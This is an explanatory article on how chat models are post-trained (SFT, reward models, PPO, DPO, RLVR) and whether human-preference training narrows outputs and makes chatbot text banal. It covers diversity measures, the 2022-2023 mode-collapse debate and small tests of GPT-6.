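# How training on human preferences can make chatbot text banal

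## The three training stages of a chat model

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies to people's messages. Developers make one in two steps. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In its classic form, post-training has three stages: the model imitates example answers that people wrote, a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers call this three-stage process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

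In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set out the version of the three stages that later work copied. The OpenAI team applied it to the base model GPT-3 and named the resulting models InstructGPT. Other researchers had already used human choices to train simulated robots, Atari-playing programs and models that summarise text. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI then used the same method for ChatGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

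Critics of RLHF argue that it ties a model's output to preferences its developers fixed in advance, which makes the writing safer and more predictable. Whether they are right depends on how each training stage changes the model's probabilities.

### The base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

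$$P(y \mid x)=\prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a continuation of it, and *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of *y*. So a base model is a probability distribution over continuations. It assigns some probability, nearly always a tiny one, to every text that could follow the prompt.

Given the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee", a base model can produce a joke, a second request ("Tell me a joke about tea"), or the rest of a forum post in which somebody complains about being asked for jokes. All of these are good predictions of what might come next on the web. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. Lambert gives a real example, in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It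 supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

Software generates text by sampling from the distribution. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts.

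Temperature, written *T*, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities just before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that after "Why did the coffee" a model gives "file" 50 per cent, "go" 40 per cent and "taste" 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1 these numbers stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 60, 38 and 2 per cent, and at 2 they become about 43, 38 and 19. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "file" every time. A user can change the temperature from one request to the next without changing the model, whereas training changes the probabilities that the temperature acts on.

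### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to prompts. The contractors wrote most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers who had tried early versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The SFT dataset contained about 13,000 prompts.

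For the coffee prompt a contractor might write: "Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged." The training software computes the probability that the model gives to each token of this answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that those probabilities rise. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

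which is the same loss as in pretraining. Two things differ. The data now consist only of prompts with good answers, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. And the software leaves the prompt's own tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not to write users' questions.

The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one, so making the example answer more likely makes others less likely, including the list of further requests. Training also affects answers to prompts outside the dataset, because the same weights produce them. To see the change, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a small base model on human-written answers and printing its output every 50 steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops.

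How long to train a model to imitate examples is partly a matter of judgement. Ouyang and colleagues went through their examples 16 times. The model's predictions on held-back examples stopped improving after the first pass, but the extra passes still raised the ratings people gave its answers.

Most example answers now come from models instead of people. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million SFT examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A chat model trained this way learns to answer largely by imitating older chat models.

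### The reward model

Comparing two jokes is easier than writing a good one, so in the second stage the SFT model answers the coffee prompt several times and a contractor ranks the answers from best to worst. In the InstructGPT project, contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons.

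The developers then need to turn choices into scores. They use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single number *r*, its reward, and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(A)-r(B))\big)}$$

When two jokes have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A joke with a one-point lead has a 73 per cent chance, and one with a three-point lead has a 95 per cent chance. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

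The reward model is the network that supplies *r*. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the last layer of an SFT model, which produces token probabilities, and training the model to output a single number. For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winning joke one point above the losing one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that nobody has rated.

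*Lecture 8*, part of the course that accompanies Lambert's book, describes several problems with using one number to represent human taste. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, and they depend on context and on how the question is framed. They can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also have many dimensions, which the reward reduces to one. Lambert still regards the formula as a useful approximation that often works well, and the InstructGPT figures partly support this. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72 per cent of the choices of contractors whose data had been used to train them, and 70 per cent of the choices of contractors whose data had not. That is close to the limit set by human disagreement, but it still means the models mispredicted more than a quarter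 of the individual choices.

### Reward maximisation

In the third stage the chat model trains on its own answers. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The software gives the model a prompt, samples an answer and passes both to the reward model, which scores the answer as a whole. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and ran this stage on 31,000 prompts, with all the scores coming from the reward model and none from people.

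The policy does not simply chase the score. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

- π is the policy, and "max" means that training looks for the policy that makes the whole expression as large as possible.
- *x* is a prompt from the dataset *D*, and *y* is an answer that the policy samples for it.
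- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, and 𝔼 means the average over many prompts and sampled answers.
- π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model, a frozen copy that training leaves alone, usually the SFT model.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, also averaged over prompts.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, and a small β lets it go further in search of reward.

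The divergence has a definition that is easy to compute. Sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

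A small example shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose the SFT model produces only three coffee jokes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the reward model scores them 1, 1 and 2. If the policy swaps the first and third probabilities, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.5, a gain of 0.3. The divergence from the SFT model, using natural logarithms, is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 × log(1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.27. With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.03, so the swap improves the policy's overall score. Raising β to 2 increases the penalty to 0.55, which is more than the gain, so the policy scores better with the original probabilities.

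The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers of a certain kind, and its scores are unreliable for text that looks very different. A policy that moves far enough from those answers will produce text that scores well but reads badly, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include endless repetition, sudden switches of language and too many special characters. InstructGPT was also trained on some ordinary pretraining text during this stage, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on standard language tests.

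The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their procedure had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

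### Variations on the pipeline

Few developers still follow the 2022 recipe to the letter. One common change removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, which links the best policy to the reward. They turned the link around. Any policy, set beside its reference model, implies a reward for each answer: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for it, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels in a comparison. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that applies to the policy directly. For a prompt *x* where the rater preferred A to B, it is

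$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on this loss. If the policy has doubled the probability of the winning joke and halved that of the losing one, and β is 0.1, the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of only 53 per cent, so training keeps widening the gap between the two jokes' probabilities. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample new answers during training, so it takes much less computing than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to six billion weights, and developers have since used it on far larger ones, including Llama 3 and Tülu 3.

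A second change is that language models now do some of the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two answers together with a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Developers use AI ratings largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model. Many developers mix the two, so much of the "human preference" data used to train a recent chat model may come from another model.

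Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences entirely with a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known solution, or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The result of the check is the reward. The developers of Tülu 3 coined the name in 2024. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of the OLMo models applied the same recipe, using two collections of maths problems and instructions with a constraint that a program can verify. A program could check that a coffee joke stays under 20 words, but not whether it is funny. For prompts in between, some developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a language model mark the answer against it.

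Over-optimisation is less of a worry when a checker replaces the reward model, and many developers have dropped the KL penalty from this stage. Lambert names Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the models trained without it. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five reinforcement-learning runs on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, all without a KL term. The runs sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the policy's probabilities unaltered.

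### What recent models use

Developers have recently combined these methods in different ways. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute for AI's open family of models, keeps three stages for both its reasoning model and its ordinary chat model: SFT, then preference tuning with DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from NVIDIA, starts with RLVR as the main stage, adds a separate stage for software engineering, and ends with RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) omits RLHF because its developers could check every training prompt with a program and did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the training signal.

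The labels have also become looser. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage after SFT, with training tasks that include chat and safety as well as maths and code. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) places Nemotron 3 Ultra in a newer group of models, along with DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models. Developers of these models first train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge them into one. During the merging step, the final model generates answers, and the specialists supply a correction for each token based on the probability they assign to it.

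Post-training was once a small final step, but it now takes most of the computing power at the largest companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates that its share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing rose from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent at the end of 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 per cent to 7. Neither company publishes its full training recipe. The makers of Olmo 3 publish theirs, along with copies of the model saved at each stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage changed in Olmo 3 but can only guess at it in ChatGPT or Claude.

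## What "banal", "over-aligned" and "mode collapse" mean

Critics of chatbot prose call it bland, banal or over-aligned, and many of them blame mode collapse. These complaints require different evidence, though people often confuse them. A reader can tell that a chatbot's email is banal just by reading it. Whether the email is over-aligned depends on what the user asked for. A single email can't show mode collapse, because mode collapse is a property of the whole distribution of answers a model might give.

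### Three complaints

Banal text is competent but predictable in its ideas and phrasing. A reader can judge whether a text is banal from one page, without knowing who or what wrote it. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes the chatbot variety as having punchy lines, a relentlessly chipper tone, and a pattern of statement followed by negation that repeats until the reader is worn out.

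The term mode collapse comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. A GAN that learned from photographs of ten kinds of animal but drew only cats would have lost nine of the ten modes. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that researchers have used the term rather loosely for language models. In the sense that matters for RLHF, mode collapse happens when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few answers even though many good ones exist.

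A collapsed model has lost variety across its answers, but each answer can still be good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes what developers see when a model collapses during reinforcement learning: the reward rises, the KL divergence settles, and each answer they inspect scores well. They would notice the lost variety only by comparing many answers. A model that answered every request for a sonnet with the same excellent sonnet would have collapsed completely, even though the sonnet wasn't banal. Varied text can also be banal, as a thousand different greetings-card verses might be.

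Text is over-aligned if training has fitted it so closely to certain preferences that it loses something the task called for. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern gives the example of chat models that steer towards rhyme when a user wants a poem without it. The rhyming poem may be good, and rhyme may be the better choice when the user hasn't expressed a preference, but this poem is over-aligned because the user asked for one that doesn't rhyme.

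*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes "default collapse", in which a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from "steerability loss", in which the model gets worse at adopting another perspective on request. The paper's example is an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default, which is fine as long as it switches to a vegan one when it learns that the user is vegan.

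To test for both, they used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, and tested them on held-out questions throughout training. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all of these questions. With more training, they also became harder to steer, and picked the trained side even when the prompt asked for the other. In most of those failures, the model could not identify which answer expressed the requested view, so it was not simply ignoring the instruction. The researchers saw both effects with RLHF and DPO too.

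Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, so their results don't show how steerable ChatGPT or Claude is. But the same distinction applies to those chatbots. A strong default isn't over-alignment if one sentence from the user can override it. Cases where the user says almost nothing are harder to classify, because someone has to judge what the task called for.

### Within a prompt, across prompts and across models

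Diversity is how much a set of answers differs, so it depends on how someone collects the set. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, defined two versions. They took 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each at a temperature of 1. For diversity within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For diversity across prompts, they took the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 as one set:

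$$\text{within}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i),\qquad \text{across}=D\big(\{O_1[1],\,O_2[1],\dots,O_N[1]\}\big)$$

*D* is any measure of diversity, *N* is the number of prompts, *Oᵢ* is the set of answers to prompt *i*, and *Oᵢ*[1] is the first answer in that set.

A model can have one kind of diversity without the other. If it has only one joke about coffee, a different one about tea, and so on for every drink, its jokes are diverse across prompts but not within a prompt. The habits Gwern complains of are mostly a failure of diversity across prompts. The same rhythm turns up whether the subject is grief or gardening, so a user who asks for only one paragraph can't notice it.

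In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguish repetition by one model from homogeneity between models, where different models give similar answers to the same prompt. Homogeneity is harder for users to escape, since switching to a competitor's chatbot won't help. Researchers dispute how alike the models are, partly because they disagree about how similar two texts must be to count as alike.

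None of this matters for a prompt with one right answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked for open-ended queries, which they define as having many plausible answers and no single correct one. They used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 short English messages that people had sent to GPT-4. It labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Of the open-ended messages, 58 per cent asked for creative content and 15 per cent for ideas. The researchers had filtered the messages for quality and length, so these counts don't give the open-ended share of all chatbot use, but they do suggest that prompts with many good answers are common.

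### Four requests

In October 2026 Mikah Sargent, a podcast host, opened five new chats with GPT-6 and asked for the capital of Australia in each. TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) reports that the answer was Canberra every time. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, as it should, because low diversity is a fault only when other answers would be as good.

A request for a joke is different. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) describes a test in which 25 jokes made up about 90 per cent of the jokes ChatGPT told, and the top four made up more than half. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers from a conventionally fine-tuned model to the prompt "Tell me a funny joke". Four are about a chicken that went to a séance to get to the other side, and three are about scientists who don't trust atoms because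 they make up everything. The other three are about a bear, a fish and another chicken.

Thousands of other jokes would do as well as these, so this is mode collapse. The atoms joke is also banal to anyone who has heard it, though someone who hasn't may laugh. It is harder to call it over-aligned, because the user asked for a funny joke, not a new one. The user has little reason to complain unless they ask for another joke and get the one about the chicken at the séance again.

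If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 100, 42 is as good an answer as 58. Collapse therefore shows only in the distribution of many answers, which should be flat. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning made the choices less even in all 15 usable pairs. For numbers from 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and test condition. For 1 to 100, the most frequent favourite was 42.

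West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, also found that post-trained models pick 7 too often, as people do. When asked for a sequence of numbers, the post-trained models avoided repeats. A random sequence contains plenty of repeats, though people tend to think they look less random. The base models came closer to chance but didn't match it. Gwern might call 42 a banal choice, and it is the most predictable one, but the problem is visible only over many draws.

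Sargent's other request to GPT-6, also made in five fresh chats, was for a short text cancelling dinner that night with a friend called Sam. He had switched off memory and custom instructions. All five replies apologised. Three said "I need to cancel dinner tonight". The other two were identical and said "I won't be able to make dinner tonight". None gave a reason or proposed a new day.

There are many good ways to cancel dinner, so the sameness of the five replies looks like small-scale mode collapse, though Sargent needed only one message and any of them would have worked. The replies are banal, but so are most texts people write to cancel dinner. They weren't clearly over-aligned either, because Sargent hadn't given a reason for cancelling, and making one up would have meant lying on his behalf.

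He then added that work had run late and Thursday was possible, and asked for a warm tone, fewer than 25 words and no emoji. All three new replies met these requirements, and one sounded to him like something he might send. When he also included two samples of a terser style, the replies matched it, and two of the three were again identical. That repetition is weaker evidence of collapse, since each added instruction leaves fewer good answers. As TWiT notes, five chats can't establish why the replies were alike. Sargent had no base model to compare with, and a high thinking setting may have contributed.

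### How researchers measure diversity

The simplest measures count words. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* words, and a common score is the number of different *n*-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. If a model tells the joke "Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged" twice, the set has 22 words, of which 11 are different, so it scores 0.5 for single words. Longer texts repeat words more, so Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for length.

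A model can raise this score by saying the same thing in new words. Rios-Sialer gives the example of an output that uses a broad vocabulary but keeps conveying one meaning, so its lexical diversity is high and its semantic diversity is low. To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow in space and measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the mean pairwise distance is the average cosine distance over every pair of answers.

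Suppose a model gives four answers, A, A, B and B, where A and B have nothing in common. Of the six pairs, A–A and B–B have a distance of 0 and the other four have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6, or about 0.67. That number is hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell from it that the model gave two different answers.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that does. They borrowed it from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* answers. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives a set of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The score is

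$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

If the answers within each group are identical and the groups are unrelated to one another, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the answers. For A, A, B and B, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the Vendi score is 2. The score would be 1 if all four answers were the same and 4 if all four were unrelated.

Friedman and Dieng also showed that average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. The effect is easy to see with 100 answers split evenly among different numbers of unrelated replies:

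| Different replies among 100 answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 |

If a model went from 20 different replies to 10, it would lose half its variety, but the mean distance would fall by only 0.05.

The Vendi score still depends on what counts as similar. If two of the ten answers count as the same whenever they tell the same joke, the shares are 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and the score is 4.1. If only identical strings count as the same, the score rises to 6.3, because some versions of the séance joke differ by a full stop or the letters "Q" and "A". With real embeddings, the similarities are rarely exactly 0 or 1. Jiang and colleagues found that randomly paired answers from their whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same prompt will usually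 be more similar, if only because they share a subject.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, October 2026) compared 21 such measures. It split diversity into variety, balance and disparity. For jokes, variety is how many different ones there are, balance is how evenly the model uses them, and disparity is how unlike one another they are. The researchers built sets of 10,000 items in which only one component changed at a time, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. The best overall was graph entropy, which is calculated after linking the texts into a network. Changes in disparity were the hardest to detect, and detection was harder in real text than in simulated data.

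Other measures use the model's probabilities directly. Entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm, the same formula as in the Vendi score's exponent. For a fair draw from 1 to 100, the exponential of the entropy is 100. If a model gives 42 half the probability and spreads the rest evenly, the figure drops to about 20, so the model is only as varied as a fair draw from 20 numbers. This works well when the answer is one token long. For longer answers, researchers often average the entropy of each next-token choice. That average can be high even if a model always ends a story the same way, because the model may have many ways to word each sentence. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats the diversity of token predictions and of whole outputs as separate quantities, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

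No diversity measure accounts for quality. Ten strings of gibberish would score higher than the ten jokes on nearly all of them, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using their measure alongside a separate measure of quality.

### The debate of 2022 and 2023

The phrase "mode collapse" caught on for language models largely through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post published on 8 November 2022 by a researcher who writes as Janus. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

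When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the replies were nearly identical. Each said that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. The base model's replies varied widely. Janus's first guess was that the tuning data had taught the model to answer controversial questions without offending anyone, and that it had answered a question about insects in the same way. If so, the replies are a clear example of over-aligned text.

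Other results didn't fit that guess. Janus asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Its answers were also lopsided when the prompt described the roll of a fair die. Nobody at OpenAI could have wanted that, and it is hard to see how a rater could have rewarded it. When Janus made the prompt look like a Python programming session, the same model gave a fairly flat distribution. The collapse depended on the kind of prompt, and questions and instructions were especially likely to trigger it.

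Janus also tried the obvious fix, a higher temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. To see why, suppose a model gives its most likely token 99 per cent and spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over a hundred others, some sensible and some not. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token keeps 88 per cent. At 2 it drops to 50 per cent, and the other half is still spread evenly over sensible and nonsensical tokens. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, but it can't restore the base model's ranking of the alternatives if training has changed it.

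On 19 November Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, but had used the same human feedback data in what it called a "similar but slightly different" way. OpenAI later explained that this meant supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that labellers had rated seven out of seven. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people for months, and none had questioned whether the model was trained with RLHF. The observations were still valid, but as evidence about supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

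RLHF could still have had an indirect effect on text-davinci-002. In the discussion under the correction, a reader reported that OpenAI's Jan Leike had said the highly rated answers used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their narrowness by imitating their answers.

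*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, directly challenged the link between RLHF and mode collapse on 20 March 2023. By then OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF. On Janus's first random-number prompt, the new model did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts, the entropies of the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models followed no clear pattern, and on some prompts the RLHF model had the higher entropy. The post also reran Janus's story about a chatbot's lawyer, in which the narrator kept walking out. The narrator left in six of ten completions from davinci, which had no post-training. One proposed explanation for why RLHF did not cause more collapse was its KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

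The post conceded that policies lose entropy when they over-optimise a reward model. It also conceded that post-training had made GPT-4's probabilities less well calibrated and lower in entropy, which OpenAI showed in a report that came out while the author was finishing the post. It claimed only that nobody had given a strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning. The post's evidence was also thin, since OpenAI's interface showed only the most probable tokens, and readers pointed out that OpenAI had not made the two tuned models from davinci.

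One commenter thought the post was measuring the wrong thing. Janus had passed on a story from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally over-trained to produce positive text. However a story began, the model steered it to a wedding party. The commenter pointed out that such a model could have ordinary entropy at each token, with varied events before the wedding, and still be badly collapsed. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems "hopelessly Hallmarkesque" and text-davinci-002's far more varied, and suggested comparing the embeddings of whole texts. The author had tried that and given up, because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

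Neither side could settle the question because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the models. Later in 2023, Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing SFT and RLHF versions of the same base model, and found that output was less diverse after RLHF.

### The argument in five premises

By now the critics' case has become more than a list of odd completions. It runs as follows:

1. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning are narrow, and show the model only a few of the ways a good answer could go.
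2. Preference ratings reward qualities that the developer has specified and qualities that raters find familiar.
3. Reward maximisation concentrates the model's probability on the answers with the highest scores.
4. Trained models show this narrowing on prompts that have many good answers.
5. The text is worse for it.

Gwern argues most forcefully for the last two. According to Gwern, outputs "start to sound the same", creative writing suffers, and models lose the ability to imitate a varied population. Gwern argues that developers accept this because post-training greatly improves the first answer a casual user sees, while the loss shows only across a large body of text. Gwern is less consistent about whether the dullness is intended. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern treats it as a side effect of preference learning, but in the essay on writers, Gwern says OpenAI deliberately made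 its models boring for commercial reasons.

Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, has experience training such models. In *Why AI writing is mid*, on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argues that training usually rewards helpfulness, clarity and honesty over style, because style is harder to measure. Developers also tune for an average user, which removes quirks, and train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects, though the best writing "unabashedly shares a clear opinion". Lambert partly blames how companies pay for ratings. Lambert doesn't think base models are the answer, because they write well only occasionally. Lambert hopes for a post-training process built around a strong personality, but no company has much commercial reason to pay for one.

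This criticism is milder than Gwern's. If the problem is what developers choose to reward, they could in principle keep the method and reward something else. A critic who blames maximisation itself has to show that it would narrow the output no matter what the raters preferred.

The premise about familiarity is called typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, describes as a systematic preference among human raters for familiar text over novel alternatives. The survey attributes mode collapse to the data as well as the algorithm. The premise is needed to explain why collapse makes text banal. If raters preferred eccentric answers, maximisation would concentrate probability on a few of them, and the model would be repetitive without being bland.

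The argument can hold without a reward model, because narrow examples alone could cause the same problem, as they may have done in text-davinci-002. Less diverse text isn't necessarily worse. Sargent's five cancellations were almost the same, but Sam, who would have received only one of them, had no reason to complain.

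## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from a narrow set of answers

The critics' first premise is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model only a few of the good ways to answer a prompt. Even if a dataset is this narrow, its effect on the model depends on how the training loss treats the good answers it leaves out.

### Good answers missing from the data

Statisticians call lowering the SFT loss maximum likelihood. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each answer to a prompt a probability equal to its share of the examples for that prompt. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, points out that this makes the loss a "proper scoring rule". So maximum likelihood doesn't in itself favour similar answers. If the examples contain many different answers to a prompt, the ideal model's answers vary just as much.

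Problems start when the training data contain only some of the good answers. Suppose there are ten equally good jokes about coffee. A base model gives each one a probability of 8 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent goes to text that isn't a joke, such as a request for one about tea. The training data contain two of the ten jokes, equally often.

| The model's probabilities | Loss | Jokes it can tell |
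|---|---|---|
| Before training: ten jokes at 8% each, 20% on other text | 2.53 | 10 |
| Ten jokes at 10% each | 2.30 | 10 |
| The two jokes in the data at 50% each | 0.69 | 2 |

A developer would probably prefer the second row, where the model always tells a joke and can still tell all ten. But the loss is far lower in the third row, because putting probability on a good joke outside the data raises the loss just as much as putting it on a non-joke. If the data had contained all ten jokes equally often, the second row would have had the lowest possible loss.

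Many SFT datasets have a single answer per prompt, so a model minimises its loss on that prompt by giving that answer a probability of 100 per cent. Developers rarely train a model that far, and because it uses the same weights for every prompt, it can learn some variety from the different answers to similar prompts. But extra passes through the data push it closer to a single answer, and Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes.

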